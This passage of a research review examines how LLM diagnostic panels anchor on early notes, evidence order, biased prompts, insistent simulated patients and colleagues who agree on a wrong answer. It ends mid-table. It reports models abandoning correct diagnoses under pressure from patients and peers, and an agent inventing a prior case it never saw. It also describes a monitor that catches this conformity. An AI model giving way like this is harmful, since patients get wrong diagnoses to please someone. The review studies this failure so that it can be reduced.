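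The evidence from staged cases is weaker. DxO outperformed most of the models it ran on, by widely varying amounts, but each single model had only one run and a simpler prompt. Liu and colleagues also used staged consultations, and their gain was not significant. Neither study let the single model use the panel's computing budget for several independent attempts.

That control needs care because independent attempts at a staged case, like the combined DxO panels, gather partly different findings. The fairest version would have several copies of the model question the patient separately, then give all their findings to one final call. It would match the panel on both tokens and the cost of tests. Five separate investigations could order five different scans, whereas a panel would have to agree on one or two. A panel that only tied on accuracy could still be the better choice if it ordered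 fewer tests, an advantage that multiple-choice exams can't measure.

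## One simulated child, many specialists: how early notes shape later opinions

A panel's accuracy doesn't show when its agents changed their minds or what persuaded them. Tracing this requires a case whose findings arrive over time and a way to question each agent along the way. Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University built both for *Ask WhAI*, which follows one simulated child through as many as 16 medical visits.

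### A case that researchers can pause and replay

The child is a seven-year-old girl who suddenly starts washing her hands obsessively, refuses food and panics when apart from her parents. She had a sore throat a few weeks earlier. The diagnosis at issue is PANDAS (paediatric autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders associated with streptococcal infections), a proposed condition in which a common throat infection sets off an immune reaction that disturbs the brain and causes sudden obsessive-compulsive symptoms or tics. Cesaroni, Pisanò and colleagues (2026) explain in *PANDAS Syndrome* that doctors dispute the diagnosis because these infections and symptoms are common at the same ages and no laboratory test can reliably confirm the link in an individual child.

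PANS is a broader label that covers the same kind of sudden onset, whatever the trigger. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) calls PANS a real diagnosis with an unknown cause.

GPT-4o plays a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist, a rheumatologist (a specialist in joint and immune disorders) and the worried parent. At each visit, one doctor talks with the parent and then writes a note in a shared medical record that doctors at later visits can read. Another agent holds the laboratory results and releases one only when a doctor orders a suitable test, much like the gatekeeper in DxO's staged cases.

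The doctors never talk to one another directly, because Moore and colleagues found that agents without a moderator tended to talk past each other. Although the setup lacks the rounds and chair of a usual panel, it isolates the effect of reading a colleague's written opinion, which is one way panel members influence each other.

After each visit, the researchers can pause the simulation and ask a doctor agent whether an infection triggered the illness. The answer stays out of the record, so it can't affect later visits. They can then replay the case with one change, such as adding a document for the agents to read, inserting a test result, hiding some notes or reordering the visits. The system reuses stored responses as long as the prompt and history are identical, so everything before the change stays the same.

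GPT-4o writes new text after the change, and its wording varies from run to run. A difference between two replays can therefore come from the change or from chance, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two.

### A bulletin from a professional body

The table gives the paediatrician's answers in four versions of the same case. In the third, the agent named its leading diagnosis instead of choosing a stance.

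| Visit | Standard question | Standard question, with bulletin | List of diagnoses first | Diagnosis and stance together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Sceptical | Viral sore throat | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | Believes | PANDAS | Believes |

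With the standard question alone, the paediatrician took until the fifteenth visit to become neutral. In the second version, all the agents began with an invented bulletin announcing that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised the syndrome as a research focus. The paediatrician was neutral by the third visit and believed in an infectious cause by the fifteenth. Most of the other doctors also became less sceptical, but the neurologist's view didn't change.

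The bulletin can reasonably affect a doctor's opinion even though it contains no information about this child. A doctor who doubts that a disease exists should give it a low starting probability, and recognition by a professional body is some reason to raise that probability.

The paediatrician's role prompt suggests a simpler explanation. It instructed the agent to follow the Academy's guidance, described the Academy as not endorsing PANDAS, and advised against jumping to rare explanations without clear evidence. The bulletin then changed the Academy's apparent position. Moore and colleagues attribute the specialists' attitudes to assumptions the model learned in training, but the prompt supplied much of the paediatrician's scepticism.

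Their broader finding about authority concerns two assumptions the agents held on to. First, the neurologist kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation of the infection theory. According to Cesaroni and colleagues, that study found no significant association between streptococcal infections and later flare-ups of symptoms. This is a reason to doubt the theory, but Moore and colleagues often saw agents mistake a failure to find an association for proof that none exists. Second, all the doctors assumed that the child must have a current infection, although related conditions can appear after the infection has cleared.

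Other documents, invented evidence and changes to the prompts had little effect on these assumptions. The agents shifted only when the researchers added a simulated Academy article stating that an infection can trigger such symptoms. That article goes further than the real Academy, which says the cause is unknown. The researchers would need to present the same text under an obscure name to show that the source mattered more than the content, but they report no such test.

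### The same child, a different question

The third version changed only the question. The researchers asked the paediatrician for its ten most likely diagnoses before asking what it believed. This paediatrician ranked PANS first by the second visit and PANDAS first by the tenth, when the one answering the standard question was still sceptical.

Moore and colleagues call this "Sherlock mode", because asking for a list seemed to free the model from its cautious character. In a revised version, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the gap as one between what the model had diagnosed and what it would report in character.

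Some of the gap may come from the labels. PANS doesn't require an infection, so an agent can name PANS at the second visit and doubt an infectious cause without contradicting itself. The two answers are harder to reconcile by the tenth visit, since PANDAS is by definition linked to a streptococcal infection. Even then, a doctor could rank a diagnosis first on a list of ten while giving it a probability of only 25% and remaining sceptical. Asking for the probability of an infectious cause would show whether the answers conflict.

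In the fourth version, the agent had to list diagnoses and state its stance. It stayed sceptical through the tenth visit and believed by the fifteenth. The researchers suggest that the combined question pushed the agent to make its answers consistent, but they report only one sequence of answers for each version. A single step on a four-option scale could easily differ in another run.

The experiment still suggests that asking agents what they think may be an unreliable way to measure anchoring. An agent playing a cautious doctor may keep giving cautious answers even when the same model, asked differently, would rank another disease first. A chair that asks each specialist only whether it accepts the leading diagnosis may record the role's attitude and miss a useful alternative.

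### Six orders of specialists

The last of the three main experiments varied the order in which the child saw the specialists. Each run had 16 visits, starting with the paediatrician. The child then had a block of three or four visits with each of the neurologist, psychiatrist and rheumatologist, returning to the paediatrician between blocks and for the last three visits. The researchers tried all six orders of these three specialists, with three runs of each, and converted the agents' stances into belief scores from 0 to 10.

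Scores ranged from about 3 to 8 and generally rose as visits accumulated. Moore and colleagues tested four comparisons and found a significant difference in each:

- Paediatricians believed more strongly in an infectious cause late in the sequence than early in it.
- A rheumatologist seen first raised the paediatrician's score the most, and a neurologist the least.
- After two specialists, the paediatrician's score was lower if the rheumatologist had not been one of them.
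- The rheumatologist's own score was higher when the neurologist had seen the child before the psychiatrist did than when the psychiatrist had gone first.

Two of these results depend on which specialists the paediatrician had heard from, so they don't show that order matters. Anyone who takes colleagues' opinions into account will find a diagnosis more likely after hearing from a supporter than from a sceptic. A stronger test of anchoring, which none of the four comparisons makes, would compare the paediatrician's final score across the six orders, once all three specialists had contributed.

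Changing the order of the specialists also changed the evidence, because a different first specialist can request different tests and so put different findings in the record. Scores could therefore differ between orders even if every agent updated correctly.

The rheumatologist's score shows the clearest effect of order, but in the opposite direction from what simple anchoring would predict. The neurologist was the most sceptical agent, so anchoring on its notes should have lowered the rheumatologist's score when those notes came first. Perhaps the neurologist ordered tests that ruled out other causes, or its objections gave the rheumatologist something to argue against.

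These results come from 18 runs of one case. A 15-visit run cost about 69 cents, so the researchers could have afforded hundreds. The statistical tests were also unpaired, so they treated scores from the same run as separate observations.

### Notes that outlast the evidence

Moore and colleagues conclude from their replays that early notes anchor later opinions. Once a doctor had written an interpretation in the record, it strongly influenced the doctors who followed, even when later evidence contradicted it. Hiding the early notes reduced the effect.

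A sample note suggests how this happens. After a negative rapid strep test, the paediatrician entered diagnosis codes for obsessive-compulsive disorder and separation anxiety disorder, wrote that the test made a current infection less likely to be the trigger, and planned a referral to a child psychiatrist. The next doctor receives a diagnosis and a plan along with the symptoms. If that doctor repeats the diagnosis in its own note, a third doctor may count it twice.

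Hiding a whole note doesn't test this explanation well, because it also removes the findings in the note, and even an agent that weighed everything correctly would change its view if it lost some of the evidence. The notes have separate sections for diagnosis codes, observations, assessment and plan, so the researchers could hide the codes and the assessment and leave the observations visible. If opinions still shifted, the earlier doctor's interpretation would be the cause. Moore and colleagues also don't report the size of the anchoring effect or how much hiding the notes reduced it.

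The researchers found that agents changed their beliefs most reliably when confronted with a contradiction, either by the parent or by an instruction to reconcile conflicting findings when writing the note. In their published example, the parent asks why the paediatrician won't test for strep after a recent sore throat, and the paediatrician cites guidelines against testing children without current symptoms. The parent replies that the family is stuck, since the illness might have a physical cause that nobody will test for. The researchers report that the paediatrician becomes only a little more open and doesn't explicitly change its position.

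The parent has also read a newspaper article in preparation and always pushes towards the infection theory. An agent that gives way to a persistent parent with a good point might also give way to one with a bad point. Testing this would need experiments with deliberately planted errors.

There is no accepted right answer to judge these agents against. Lynne and Agrawal (2026), in *Pediatric Autoimmune Neuropsychiatric Disorders Associated with Streptococcal Infections (PANDAS)*, review the evidence on both sides and conclude that research has neither proved nor disproved the condition. A neurologist agent that stays sceptical through 16 visits may be anchored, or it may have a defensible view that many real neurologists share. The rheumatologist agent's quick acceptance is no more clearly correct than that scepticism.

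Researchers can still detect some faults without a right answer, such as an agent misreading a study or changing a belief when only the order of the facts changes. Repeating the simulation with a disease that a test can confirm would also show which agents were wrong. Until then, *Ask WhAI* is mainly a demonstration of a method, tried on one invented case with a model from 2024.

### Order effects in larger experiments

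Later studies have tested the effect of evidence order on many more cases, and some kept the evidence itself the same. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of single observations. After each observation, a model could wait or submit a diagnosis from a list of ten. They marked the point where the evidence first sufficed to identify the correct disease, then shuffled only the observations before that point.

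Shuffling changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases across the nine models tested. But when a model reached the marked point under both orders, it assigned nearly the same probabilities to the ten diseases. So the order seems to have affected the decision to stop and answer more than the model's eventual reading of the evidence. In some of the changed cases, the model answered under one order but never under the other.

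*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) found a similar pattern with laboratory results. When the results came at the second of ten turns, models answered immediately 75.0% of the time, compared with 13.9% when they came much later. For diseases that don't depend mainly on laboratory tests, answering early (premature closure) led to many more errors.

Order matters less when a model receives all the information at once. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the positions of two conflicting documents on a page of search results. When the agents had to open documents step by step, the swap had a detectable effect in nine of ten models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When they received all the documents in full at the start, the swap had no detectable effect in nine of ten.

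The order of speakers matters too. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates on exam questions between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. When the strong and weak models initially disagreed and the group chose one of their two original answers, the strong model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time if it spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Both were higher than the 62.3% the strong model achieved alone, although each debate took twelve messages and the single model gave one answer.

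The effect of speaking order sometimes fades during a discussion. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three agents discussing subjects such as abortion and climate change. The first speaker shifted all three agents' attitudes in the opening rounds, but by the concluding remarks attitudes were much the same whoever had spoken first. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the first speaker still had an advantage after four rounds, so extra rounds don't reliably remove it.

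### Failing to ask and failing to update

A diagnostician that misses a disease in a staged case may never have requested the decisive finding, or may have received it but given it too little weight. A better plan for ordering tests can help only with the first error.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 single models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each presented in three stages. A haematologist wrote the cases for the study, so they couldn't have appeared in training data. The first stage was an outpatient visit, the second was a hospital work-up with scans and biopsies, and the third added genetic results and the full treatment history. At each turn, the model either requested one piece of information or committed to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

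The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 68.1% across its marks for the diagnosis, the list of alternatives and the treatment. The mean across all models was 56.3%. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two stages, but only 25.7% in the third and last stage. They averaged 7.5 requests in the first stage and 1.8 in the third, often leaving the genetic results unread. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be because stronger models are better at both asking and diagnosing.

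Braitsch and colleagues also find "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" in how diagnoses changed between the first and last stages:

| First-stage diagnosis | Number | Fully correct at the last stage | Wrong or only partly correct at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 307 | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Wrong or only partly correct | 323 | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

These numbers are weaker evidence of anchoring than they appear. Across both rows, 58.4% of final diagnoses were wrong or only partly correct. If the first diagnosis were unrelated to the last, that share would be 58.4% in each row. The actual shares are only about seven points away, one higher and one lower. Differences in case difficulty and model ability could produce a gap that size without any anchoring.

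The standard for a correct answer also rose between stages. At first, naming the disease was enough, but the last stage required its genetic subtype and risk category. In one case, 29 models correctly diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder at the start, but 26 of them later lost full credit. They correctly changed the diagnosis to acute leukaemia when the disorder progressed, but left out part of the classification.

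A model that never requests the genetic results can't name the subtype, however well it weighs evidence. The models left three-quarters of the last stage's information unread, so failing to ask probably explains many of the lost marks. The study doesn't show how many, because it has no version in which the models received all the results without asking.

The problem was hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Another model graded 1,008 samples of that reasoning, rating 91% as high quality and finding errors such as anchoring in only 8.8%. Reasoning can be sound given the available facts even when a crucial fact is missing.

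*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison between giving a model the whole record and making it question the patient. Its simulated patients each have one to four diseases, and a model's score measures the overlap between its list of diagnoses and the true list, where 1 is a perfect match. On one of the paper's two sets of patients, GPT-5.6 scored 0.46 with the whole record and 0.29 when it had to ask questions. About three-quarters of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore remained even when the model had the whole record.

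GPT-5.6 still missed diagnoses when it was given the evidence a more efficient questioner had collected. In patients with two equally severe diseases, it found the one whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other. Making it ask up to 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. But these patients are synthetic combinations of separate illnesses, and missing a second disease is a different error from failing to replace a wrong diagnosis.

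The clearest example of models failing to update comes from emergency triage. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models judge a patient's urgency at five points in a fixed conversation with a nurse. Because the models didn't choose the questions, any failure came from how they used the text. Removing the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, changed their ratings throughout the conversation, while removing later turns made almost no difference.

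On 50 of these conversations, the researchers let models and three clinicians decide when they had heard enough. They measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians usually waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295, so the conversations evidently contained enough information to judge urgency. Models could pick out warning signs from the later turns. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on.

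Assigning roles can narrow what each agent requests, even though several specialists might together ask for more than one model would. In the simulated child's case, when Moore and colleagues asked the psychiatrist agent why it had not ordered a strep test, it replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." The paediatrician agent, following its guidelines, had also declined to order one.

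## What happens when the first impression is made wrong on purpose

The simulated child's illness has no agreed diagnosis, so Moore and colleagues could not measure how much the early notes reduced accuracy. Other researchers use cases with a known answer and plant a wrong first impression in only some runs. They can then measure the harm by comparing accuracy with and without the planted error, which they could not do from transcripts alone. They have planted the error in an agent's instructions, in the patient's story and in the answers of the agent's colleagues.

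### A doctor with instructions to be biased

In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (2025), Hassan, Liu and colleagues simulated consultations with four agents, all running on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent had up to ten turns to question a patient agent and order tests from a third agent. It could then talk to one specialist agent for up to five turns before giving its diagnosis. The cases came from MedQA exam questions and picture quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with text descriptions in place of the pictures.

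The researchers added a short statement of bias to the doctor's prompt and left the specialist's prompt neutral. They tried 22 cognitive biases and 11 prejudices about the patient, each on 25 cases from each source. The table gives the doctor's accuracy under some of them. "False consensus", a term from psychology, means overestimating how many people share one's view.

| Planted bias | Instruction to the doctor, in short | Exam cases | Journal cases |
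|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% | 52% |
| Anchoring | Early mention of chest pain dominates your thinking | 76% | 44% |
| Confirmation | You are initially confident that this is cancer | 68% | 48% |
| False consensus | Most colleagues who heard the symptoms believe it is cancer | 76% | 32% |
| Bandwagon | Most doctors at your hospital call these symptoms cancer | 68% | 24% |
| Frequency | Most doctors diagnose similar symptoms as cancer | 72% | 44% |
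| Premature closure | You quickly settled on cancer and stopped considering alternatives | 48% | 44% |
| Omission | You hesitate to recommend aggressive treatment | 76% | 40% |

All 22 cognitive biases lowered accuracy on both sets of cases, with a median loss of 12 points. Each case is worth four points, so the loss from the anchoring instruction amounted to only one exam case and two journal cases. The paper's discussion, however, gives the loss from anchoring on exam cases as 18 points, which matches the average for eight other biases.

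The researchers also compared every biased version with a single unbiased run on 25 cases from each source. The unbiased doctor got 13 of the 25 journal cases right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 70%. If that run scored high by chance, even a harmless instruction would seem to lower accuracy.

Some of the results suggest that this happened. The false consensus, bandwagon and frequency instructions differ little except in wording, yet accuracy on the journal cases ranged from 24% to 44%. The omission instruction concerns treatment and gives no reason to prefer any diagnosis, but accuracy on those cases still fell by 12 points. The prejudice instructions named no disease and didn't specify the patient's race or religion, but the median loss with them was also 12 points.

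The premature closure result is harder to dismiss, because the doctor got eight more exam cases wrong. But the instruction makes such errors almost inevitable, since a model that obeys an order to settle on cancer will misdiagnose most patients who have something else.

Hassan and colleagues don't report whether the specialist corrected the biased doctor or followed it. They had a language model count the disagreements in each consultation but didn't publish the counts, and they didn't run a version without a specialist. The results therefore show only that access to an unbiased specialist did not prevent the largest losses. Under premature closure, the doctor's answers were much worse even though the exam consultations mentioned 6.2 possible diagnoses on average, slightly more than the 5.9 in the unbiased runs.

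The biases had no consistent effect on how many tests the doctor ordered. On average, the biased doctor ordered slightly more tests on exam cases (0.55 per patient, up from 0.48) and slightly fewer on journal cases (0.49, down from 0.64). The biases that changed testing most were not the ones that reduced accuracy most. Because the doctor averaged fewer than one test per patient, the diagnosis usually depended on the conversation, and there were few test results that could correct a wrong idea.

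Hassan and colleagues took their doctor's prompt from *AgentClinic*, which had already tested biased doctors and patients and found smaller effects. With GPT-4, average accuracy fell from 52% to 50.3% when the doctor had a cognitive bias and to 48% when the patient had one. With Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker open model, accuracy fell from 37% to 29% with a biased doctor and to 35% with a biased patient. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are outdated. The version of *AgentClinic* published in April 2026 adds newer models to its other tests but not to the bias tests.

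GPT-4's resistance came partly from refusing the instruction, which it openly did in 25 of 215 dialogues testing gender bias. Part of the larger loss in the later study may therefore come from GPT-4.1 obeying the prompt more readily, which would be little evidence of which model is inherently more biased.

Planting the same kind of sentence in an exam question gives a cleaner comparison of models. *HALF* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, lost 1.9 points on average. GPT-4.1 lost 9.2 points when the question mentioned that a wrong diagnosis was frequent. DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 points to the same cue and 20 when the question mentioned a false consensus among doctors. DeepSeek-V3 also ran most of the panels in *MedAgentBoard*, so a panel can be built on a model that is very sensitive to mentions of what other doctors think.

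### A patient who arrives with a diagnosis

In practice, the wrong idea often comes from the patient. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turns 1,273 MedQA questions into conversations between a simulated patient and a single model. In the neutral version, the patient gives a full and balanced account. In the biased version, the patient believes one of the wrong answer options, stresses whatever supports it and plays down the rest, but leaves no facts out. After three rounds, the model chooses among the four options.

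The study measures how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses between neutral and biased conversations, and what share of its errors match the patient's belief. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 39 points, from 64% to 25%, and 81% of its errors matched that belief. In 1,000 biased consultations, it would give about 750 wrong answers, roughly 600 of which would agree with the patient.

Each question has three wrong options, so Zuo and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model is following the patient if more than one-third of its wrong answers match the patient's suggestion. That threshold is too low because the patient suggests the most plausible wrong option, which would account for many errors anyway. This may partly explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of 46.7%. The neutral conversations could provide a better threshold, but the study sorts those answers only into right and wrong.

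Simple remedies helped little. Making the models' output less random did not help in the biased conversations. A warning about patient bias improved GPT-3.5 by 7.8 points but made two other models slightly worse. An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects helped all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

The researchers had more success when they gave the finished conversation to a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and let it make the diagnosis. They report that this recovered between 90% and 139% of the lost accuracy for five of the six models. But o1-mini is a better diagnostician than most of the models it replaced, and it also raised accuracy in the neutral conversations. The fairer question is how much the biased patient still cost once o1-mini was judging both versions:

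| Model that talked to the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Points lost | Points lost with o1-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

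The second judge roughly halved the loss for the weaker models but increased it for GPT-4o. When o1-mini interviewed the patient itself, it lost only 2.1 points. A judge that reads another model's interview apparently repeats part of the error, perhaps because the transcript includes the first model's replies as well as the patient's story. The early notes in the simulated child's record may have had a similar effect.

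All six of these models are old, and Zuo and colleagues point out that their patient is more stubborn than most real ones. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 1,391 cases. The model first gave a ranked list of diagnoses. The patient then pushed a belief for three turns without adding any clinical information, so the model had no good reason to change its diagnoses.

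When the belief was a plausible wrong diagnosis, the nine models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Some older open models accepted diseases that don't exist. Gemma-3-27B moved an invented condition to the top of its list in half of the conversations.

Adoption rates understate the problem, because models often left their first diagnosis for a third one that nobody had proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible wrong belief. On the exam cases, it and Claude Sonnet 5 each lost about 12 points of accuracy, more than GPT-4o lost with Zuo and colleagues' patient. The two experiments apply pressure differently, so newer models aren't necessarily worse, but they clearly still have the weakness seen in the 2024 models. In the newer experiment, the researchers switched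 off the models' extended reasoning, which may have increased the losses, since the two reasoning models in the earlier experiments, o4-mini and o1-mini, each lost only about two points.

The result most relevant to panels came from a patient who named no disease and only expressed mild doubt. This changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than three of the four kinds of patient who argued for a specific illness. High confidence gave limited protection. After a bare objection, MedGemma-27B, a model trained further on medical data, gave up 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain, compared with 1.9% after a neutral question. The other models gave up more after an objection, up to 93.5%. If an objection with no content can do this, a critic whose role is to object will overturn many correct diagnoses, as happened in Almasoud's debates.

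### Colleagues who agree on a wrong answer

In a panel, the pressure comes from other agents. Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, scripted these agents to always give the same wrong answer, then recorded whether an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or a smaller version of that model adopted it. The researchers chose a wrong answer that the agent had not given on its own, so on exam questions, an agent that adopted it had always changed its answer.

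A wrong answer from one colleague had no effect on the agent in 20 exam cases. When two colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, and in 12 of those it had previously been right. The colleagues gave no arguments for their answers. In a separate set of 100 cases, the agent adopted 42% of wrong answers stated confidently and 14% of hedged ones. A false notice from an automated screening system was about as effective as the colleagues' answers.

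Chest X-rays produced higher rates. In the clearest test, the agent had to say whether each of 150 films showed a medical device such as a tube or a pacemaker. It was right on 143 when working alone. After two agents presented as senior radiologists gave the wrong reading, it followed them on 92 films, including 85 it had read correctly on its own.

On a second set of 35 X-rays, the agent gave the wrong reading 40% to 46% of the time on its own and 97% to 100% of the time after hearing its colleagues. These images came from only ten patients and carried added marks such as a watermark. A re-run of a similar experiment on another hospital's films gave different results from the original on about half of 417 cases. The researchers attribute this to software that drew the marks in a different font. The result for the films with devices is more dependable because those films had no added marks.

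An agent is sometimes right to follow two colleagues who disagree with it. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one says yes and the other two say no, the answer is no with 70% probability, and the first agent should switch. Switching is harmful in this experiment because the colleagues are scripted to be always wrong, whereas it was helpful in Ke and colleagues' study because they chose misdiagnosed cases. The experiment measures how easily an agent gives way, but a panel's accuracy also depends on how often the other agents are right.

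*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares the effects of wrong and right peers, and reports that wrong peers mislead more easily than right peers correct. This would be a problem for panels, because the gains from correction would have to outweigh losses that happen more readily.

Agents also defer to their colleagues when the colleagues' answers are not scripted. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates among copies of one model. When two copies of Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on a professional-medicine question, an agent switched to its partner's answer 54.3% of the time and kept its own 39.2% of the time. Since the agents are identical, neither answer deserves more trust on average, so the two rates should be about equal.

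The researchers explain the gap by extending the urn model from their earlier work on debate. For example, an agent's urn might hold ten balls, five for its own answer, three for its partner's and two for others. If the agent reads both answers and adds one ball for each, it will keep its own answer with probability 6/12 (50%) and switch to its partner's with probability 4/12 (33%). If it gives its partner's answer five times the weight of its own, the probabilities become 6/16 (37.5%) and 8/16 (50%), so it is more likely to switch than to keep its answer, even though the evidence is the same.

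The proposed remedy is to remove the labels that mark which answer is the agent's own. On the medical questions, Llama then kept its own answer 54.9% of the time and switched 39.2% of the time, almost the reverse of the rates with labels. The theory predicts equal rates without labels, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues used simple instructions to make an agent less likely to adopt its peers' wrong answer. On 120 hard exam cases, the agent adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time with no special instruction, 37% after a warning that its peers might be mistaken, and 12% when the prompt framed the discussion as a critical review. The critical-review framing was less effective on questions drawn from real X-ray reports, where it reduced adoption from 72% to 37%.

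An agent that distrusts its colleagues may also reject good advice. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites work in which step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it was wrong or correct. A dissenting colleague doesn't reliably reduce conformity either. In one study it cites, a peer who broke the unanimity with a different wrong answer reduced conformity, but in another, on multiple-choice questions, a single peer with the right answer increased it in most models.

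### Which errors discussion repaired

An error in one agent's instructions should be the easiest for a panel to fix, because the other agents don't share it. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* reports the only experiment here in which discussion fixed such an error. There, a devil's advocate challenged the hasty first agent. In Hassan and colleagues' experiment, the specialist had no instruction to challenge the doctor, and the biased doctor made the final decision.

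When the patient's own story creates the wrong first impression, a panel can correct it only if the contrary facts are on record. Zuo and colleagues' patients did mention those facts, and a second model used some of them, but there was no discussion. Neither study of patients' beliefs used a panel. Specialists who all read the same slanted story may start from the same wrong diagnosis. A panel might do better if each specialist could question the patient separately, since o1-mini lost little accuracy when it conducted its own interview.

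Discussion spreads a colleague's wrong answer, so the correction has to come from outside the discussion. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested a monitor that asks an agent the same question again without the transcript and raises a flag if the new answer doesn't match its colleagues'. On X-rays, the monitor caught 75% to 79% of the cases in which an agent had adopted a colleague's answer, and it raised a false alarm in 13% to 21% of the other cases. A second model that read only the transcript couldn't tell adoption from genuine agreement on the X-rays because it never saw the images. A panel that stores each specialist's first opinion, as Bokov and colleagues' does, already has most of what such a check needs.

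In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked for the moments in simulated consultations when an agent's reasoning was easiest to sway. Correct interventions at those moments raised accuracy by up to 40%, and wrong or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. The gain shows that agents can use good advice, but someone who supplies a correct hint already knows something the panel doesn't. The result leaves open where a panel would get such advice without a human who has the answer.

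### Planted errors and spontaneous ones

Telling a model to be biased tests whether it follows instructions as much as it tests its judgment. Hassan and colleagues' recency prompt mentions another doctor's patient with cancer. In a published excerpt, the doctor agent instead says that the case resembles "the viral myocarditis case I saw earlier this week." The agent had seen no such case, so it was acting out the kind of bias the prompt described. The supplement to *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* describes prompting as "only a coarse proxy" for entrenched prejudice.

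The experiments with patients and colleagues come closer to ordinary use. Researchers plant the misleading statement but don't tell the agent how to respond, so if it gives way, that reflects the model's own tendency. Choi and colleagues' debates and Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations come closer still, because they contain no planted statement. In the triage conversations, removing the patient's genuine opening complaint changed the ratings throughout.

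Planting an error can make discussion look either better or worse than it is. An agent told to stop considering alternatives may reject good arguments that would otherwise have persuaded it, so the experiment can understate how well discussion corrects errors. It can also overstate this, because the researcher plants the error in only one agent. When a model misreads a case without any prompting, all its copies on a panel may make the same mistake.

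## What agreement after discussion is worth, and the effect of the chair

A panel that makes mistakes can still be useful if a clinic can tell which of its answers to distrust. The simplest rule is to accept an answer when every agent votes for it and hand the case to a doctor otherwise. Handing over a case because the system's answer looks unreliable is called deferral. The rule saves work only if most votes are unanimous, and it protects patients only if wrong answers usually come with a split vote.

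Researchers often judge such a warning by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect warning scores 100, and an uninformative one scores 50. If 60% of a panel's wrong answers and 20% of its right answers come with a split vote, then in 48% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, only the wrong answer has the split vote. The two tie in another 44%, so the AUROC is 48 + 22 = 70.

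### Votes before and after consultation

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured how discussion affects this warning. They reduced the MedAgents procedure to three specialists, one round and nine model calls. The agents vote once after analysing the question separately and again after reading a short report that merges their analyses. A last call gives the panel's answer. The researchers tested how well each set of votes warned of errors in that same answer.

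They used 1,272 MedQA questions and 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese medical benchmark, and ran the panel on three open models. These are the results on MedQA:

| Model | Unanimous votes, before → after | Accuracy of unanimous votes, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 69.2 → 54.3 |
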